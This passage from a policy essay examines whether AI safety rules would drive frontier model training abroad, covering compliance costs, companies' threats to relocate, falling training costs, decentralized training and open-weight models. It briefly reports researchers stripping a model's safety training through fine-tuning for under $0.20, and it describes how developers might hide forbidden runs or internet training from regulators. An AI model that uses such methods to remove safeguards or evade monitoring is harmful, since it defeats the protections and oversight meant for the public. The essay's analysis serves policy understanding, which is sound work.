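| Rule | Possible cost | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | 0.14% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fine of up to $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.43% |
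| EU AI Act | Fine of up to 3% of revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion | 86% |
| Proposed 60- to 90-day wait | $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion in rent, if chips sat idle | 360% to 540% |

A company that follows the rules pays no fines and mainly has to pay people to test models and write reports. If a developer employed fifty people for this at $400,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year, about 0.2% of what OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". The European fine is large enough to worry a board, but a developer couldn't avoid it by training elsewhere.

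Federal commitments are even lighter because they are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that objected could have declined to sign, which would have been much easier than moving to Abu Dhabi.

These costs are too small to drive anyone out, just as pollution rules cost most American factories too little to make them move in the study by Ederington, Levinson and Minier. Proposals from the autumn of 2026 would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Anthropic's own draft bill was milder. *Anthropic to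 revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, from The Next Web, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The table's figure for the wait is the rent that Anthropic would pay SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, over two or three months. It greatly overstates the loss on that contract, since the chips could answer customers' questions in the meantime. Falling behind a rival that doesn't wait could be more expensive. If the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, then in 60 or 90 days it grows by a factor of

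5<sup>60/365</sup> ≈ 1.30 or 5<sup>90/365</sup> ≈ 1.49

So the rival's next run could be 30% to 49% larger. A developer that faced one such wait would be foolish to spend two years building a site abroad to avoid it. Moving would make more sense if it faced a new wait several times a year and could rent a finished cluster in the Gulf. If the government refused permission for a run, the developer could not solve the problem with paperwork. A refusal would be much closer to the bans that sent patients abroad than any rule in force in December 2026 is.

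### What companies did after threatening to leave

Companies have often warned that they, or their staff, would leave over AI rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned law but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin that year and signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had been lobbying for a softer law. A threat to leave can help a company in such bargaining even if it never means to leave.

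Other companies delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard in most of the world in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Meta still trained the models and released them elsewhere.

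OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would be pointless because the bill was not limited to companies with headquarters in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed SB 53 a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over a separate dispute about the company's restructuring. OpenAI reached an agreement with the state's attorney general the next month and stayed.

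No leading developer is known to have moved its training to another country because of an AI safety law. That should make legislators skeptical when companies threaten to move, though companies have had little reason to do so yet. The rules that passed were mild, partly because companies had lobbied against stricter ones, and little frontier training took place in Europe or California to begin with.

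### The industry's warning and its critics

Industry and government officials usually argue more broadly that strict rules would let rivals win even if no company moved abroad. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI told the White House that China was determined to overtake America by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a national security policy.

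Abiri, a law professor, disputes the assumption that a country can gain a lasting lead by dropping its safety rules. The performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any advantage from moving faster would soon fade, while the dangers would remain. He also argues that regulation slows companies less than they claim, because clear rules reduce uncertainty. If every country deregulates to keep up with the others, all of them end up less safe.

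Abiri's point about uncertainty is the most relevant to relocation, because lenders want settled law before they finance a data center. But much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which make production more expensive without forbidding it. He also writes that investment flows toward regulated markets, but those markets also tend to be rich, so it is hard to tell whether regulation attracts the investment.

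If leads last only months, as he argues, a developer gains little by moving abroad to keep one. But a country that restricts training could also lose its lead within months to a foreign rival that never had to move. Market rules partly address this, because they also apply to that rival if it wants to sell in the strict country. Abiri cites a 2025 paper in which Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect AI rules to stay largely fragmented, with only occasional harmonization. Developers will therefore probably still have laxer places to choose from.

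### When market access works

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies follow EU rules worldwide so they can sell in Europe. The effect is strongest when the market is large, its customers can't easily move, and making a separate version of the product for it is expensive.

Frontier models fit this fairly well. Europe's customers won't move abroad to get access to a model. If the EU required developers to train a model differently, making a separate European version could mean a second training run at $700 million. A developer that expected $2 billion in profit from Europe would pay for the second run if it had to, but it would save money by training one model that met the European rule and selling it everywhere. If it expected only $300 million, it would leave Europe out. Developers can easily release a model in some countries and not others,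 as Meta showed, so the threat of losing a market can change how a company trains only if the market is worth more than the cost of following the rule.

Developers have more to lose if governments act together. A developer could give up the European market and still earn a great deal in America. But if the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan all refused to admit models from forbidden training runs, the developer would lose most of the world's richest customers, and a permissive host country of ten million people could not replace them.

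A government that trains a model for its army, its intelligence service or its own scientists pays with tax money and sells nothing, so barring the model from the European market would cost it no revenue. The EU AI Act also doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. To restrain such a government, others would have to use chip controls, sanctions or diplomacy.

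A private developer that keeps its best model to itself is harder to regulate. It could make money without selling access, by using the model to write software, trade shares or design the next model. An AI company might sell an older, legal model in New York and Paris while running a forbidden one in Abu Dhabi. The proposed 60- to 90-day wait has the same weakness as a market rule, because it concerns a company's internal use of a model, possibly before any customer sees it.

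The company in that example still depends on its customers, so a legislature could bar it from selling anything if it had trained a forbidden model anywhere, instead of checking only the model on sale. Rules that apply to the company can also cover internal use, as SB 53's regular reports do. Enforcing either kind of rule requires someone to discover a model that the company has every reason to hide, and satellite images of its data center won't reveal it. Enforcement would depend heavily on auditors and on employees willing to talk. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers, but that protection is less useful to an engineer who lives in Abu Dhabi and works for a company with no office in California.

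## What could make advanced training as easy to move as a clinic?

The most advanced models will probably stay expensive to train, but training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. If a government banned training any model better than Grok 4, breaking the law would at first require a data center visible to satellites. Some years later, it might require only a few racks of chips in a rented office, and the work could move almost as easily as John Zhang's embryo did.

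### How fast does the same ability get cheaper to train?

Developers need less compute each year for the same result because they find better training methods and data. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Newer estimates tend to be higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

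The most direct method is to pick a level of ability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. This works poorly because few models have both comparable test scores and a known training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found that the compute needed fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but calls the method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used judgment to weight some ability levels more than others in reaching its figure. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60-fold was too high but threefold too low.

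Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that predicts unseen text as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, after about fifty times less computation. The run cost around $0.5 million, which the owner of a fertility clinic could afford. That figure excludes the years of research behind the method and the further training a base model needs to become a useful assistant.

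These rates determine how long a law has before a forbidden run becomes cheap. The time for a $1 billion run to fall to $10 million, a hundredfold drop, is

years = log 100 ÷ log *r*

where *r* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If the cost falls threefold a year, the answer is 2 ÷ 0.477 ≈ 4.2 years.

Cost should fall faster than the compute required, because chips' performance per dollar is rising 49% a year. At that rate, a threefold fall in compute in a year becomes a 4.5-fold fall in cost. The table shows both compute and cost.

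| Yearly fall | Years to $10 million if cost falls at this rate | Years to $10 million if compute falls at this rate and chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Ho's range therefore implies a wait of between one and four years. A legislature could spend that long passing the law.

The number of chips matters more to relocation than the price. A cluster at the November rule's threshold, about 758 H100s, would need 53 years to repeat the Grok 4 run with 2025 methods. By July 2027, two years after Grok 4's release, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six months if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, or in almost six years if it falls threefold a year.

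### Why the frontier stays expensive

Leading developers also use the better methods, but they spend the savings on more ambitious models. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. If that continued for the 4.2 years in the example, the cost of the leading run would rise from $1 billion to about $190 billion, while the cost of matching the original model fell to $10 million. Developers would probably run short of money or electricity first, since $190 billion is about a quarter of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on everything in 2026. Still, old abilities can get cheaper to reproduce while frontier training gets more expensive.

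Large developers may also gain more from each improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Ho's account of the experiment, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10<sup>16</sup>. The paper attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more as training runs get bigger. A group with a few hundred chips would then get less benefit than the headline rates of progress suggest.

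That evidence is only suggestive. The experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better data. Magic's fiftyfold saving came from a run of only about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so small developers can evidently make large gains too.

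### The price of an answer is a different number

In September 2026, Roodman and Bye reported for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model, and is only weak direct evidence about the cost of training one. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

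Prices like these fall partly because chips improve and competitors cut their margins, neither of which helps anyone train a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for only about threefold.

Developers can even make answers cheaper by spending more on training, because a small model trained for much longer than usual can match a larger one that costs more to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. So a country's citizens could be able to run excellent models for almost nothing while nobody there can afford to train one. Gomes (2026) makes this point about poorer countries in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

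### Spreading one run over many sites

A developer could also avoid needing a large data center by splitting a run among many small ones. The obstacle is communication between them. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own batch of data and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then have to average their results and apply the same update, or they would end up with different models. They do this after every batch, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times in a run.

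Inside a data center, very fast cables carry this traffic, but a home internet connection would be far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs 235,000 of them, so training would take around 5,000 years.

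DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, cuts the number of exchanges between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in their experiments. The sites then average the changes to their copies and start again from a shared model. This reduces the traffic 500-fold for a small loss in quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data center.

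Later methods also shrink each message by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to a few bits. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined these ideas in the largest training run over the internet as of March 2026. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which cut traffic more than 4,000-fold compared with ordinary training. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join or leave without permission. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model, and the organizers used a blockchain to coordinate and reward the participants.

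About 20 participants took part at a time, according to Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*. That suggests roughly 160 chips, or 400 H100-equivalents. They trained a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read. A standard approximation gives the compute:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

That is about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and about a ten-thousandth of what a frontier run would use in December 2026 if the growth trend has held. The model slightly beat Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, on a broad knowledge test and did slightly worse on some common-sense tests. Clark thought it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. We would expect a lag of about that length, since a thousandfold shortage of compute equals three years of progress at tenfold a year.

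The computing power used in training runs over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet training would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts that it will, because the organizers would have to attract an enormous number of chips. A network with the peak speed of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, which simulated proteins for medical research, could complete only about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage a 2025 frontier run, but Bitcoin pays its participants very well.

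Large companies can use the same methods with far more hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, spread over sites with a combined 10 gigawatts. Google researchers are still improving the technique, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Splitting such large runs could help relocation, since several permissive countries could each host part of a run that none has the electricity to host alone. They would still need millions of scarce chips, and each site would be easy to see.

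Training over the internet is harder to regulate because it uses clusters too small to find easily. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to look for the regular transfers that such training produces. But competent organizers might disguise the transfers, and each reduction in the size threshold means inspecting many more buildings.

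### At sea or in orbit

The law leaves developers very few places outside every government's jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts a ship on the high seas under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and gives a coastal state jurisdiction over installations built for economic purposes within 200 nautical miles of its shore. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the country that registers it, and requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space.

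Training on a ship would leave more room for regulatory arbitrage, because the owner can register the ship in a permissive country. The ship would need at least 73 megawatts of power for a cluster of 35,000 Blackwell chips, along with fuel, spare parts and a port that would accept it. It would also need the chips themselves, and an American license for them may be no easier to get for a ship than for a data center on land.

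The early projects were very small. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025. On its own, that chip would take about 40,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. But in January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. Because it would need such permission, an American company would gain little independence from Washington by training in orbit.

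### Moving a file instead of a data center

A developer that wants an advanced model may not need to train one from scratch, because it can download an open-weight model. Barnett puts the size of the best ones at around one terabyte. A fast office connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in a little over two hours. Barnett also notes that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once a developer has published the file, the location of the training makes little difference, which is one reason the argument over Kimi K3 and Thailand came too late to affect who could use the model.

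A small group can then train the model a little further, which is known as fine-tuning, to teach it a specialty or remove the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid this safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models have the same weakness wherever developers let customers modify them. But developers can cancel a customer's access to a closed model, while nobody can recall a model that has been downloaded.

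Distillation works even when the better model is closed, because anyone with an ordinary customer account can collect its answers and move them across a border. The smaller model learns from these polished answers instead of extracting everything from raw text. In an early example that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Those models were tiny by today's standards, and the reduction in compute may be smaller for the most advanced ones.

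Open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on benchmarks, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap to the frontier is larger because leading developers have stronger, unreleased models.

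All these shortcuts depend on someone doing a large training run first. Moonshot and Amazon need big clusters to produce models this good, and they choose to give the models away. If the countries that supply the chips also restricted training, or if the companies stopped publishing, small groups could keep adapting the models they already had but would get no better ones. A developer that relies mainly on distillation would also slow down once the model it distills from stopped improving. Open-weight models therefore let existing abilities spread almost without limit, but new abilities still come from the few companies that can pay for large runs.

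### Does it matter if the copies are a few months old?

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks people exaggerate the threat from open models, because the leading companies' models also get cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Tabarrok is writing about competition, but a similar argument applies to safety. If defenders always have better models than attackers, they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers find them with weaker models. A lead of three to six months might be enough time to do this.

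This is most plausible in cybersecurity, where a company can release a fix within hours, though many users take months to install it. It is much less plausible for biological weapons. A model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus would remain a threat however good the newest models were, unless vaccines and other protection were already in place. For threats like this, the date when anyone can train or download such a model matters more than how far it lags behind the frontier.

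The argument also assumes that frontier models keep improving. A restriction on frontier training would stop the defenders' models from improving too, and developers in permissive countries could catch up in months. Defenders in strict countries could still run their existing models, and would have far more chips to run them on, but they would gradually lose their lead in model quality.

Barnett concludes that limits on large training runs would hold for only a few months unless governments also restricted research into more efficient training. He proposes tracking the relatively small number of researchers who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. He acknowledges that this would fail if they moved to countries that refuse to cooperate. Researchers need no export license and take their knowledge with them, so this part of AI development could move as easily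 as embryologists can. They might not even need to move if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, since models running on ordinary permitted chips could then discover the more efficient methods.
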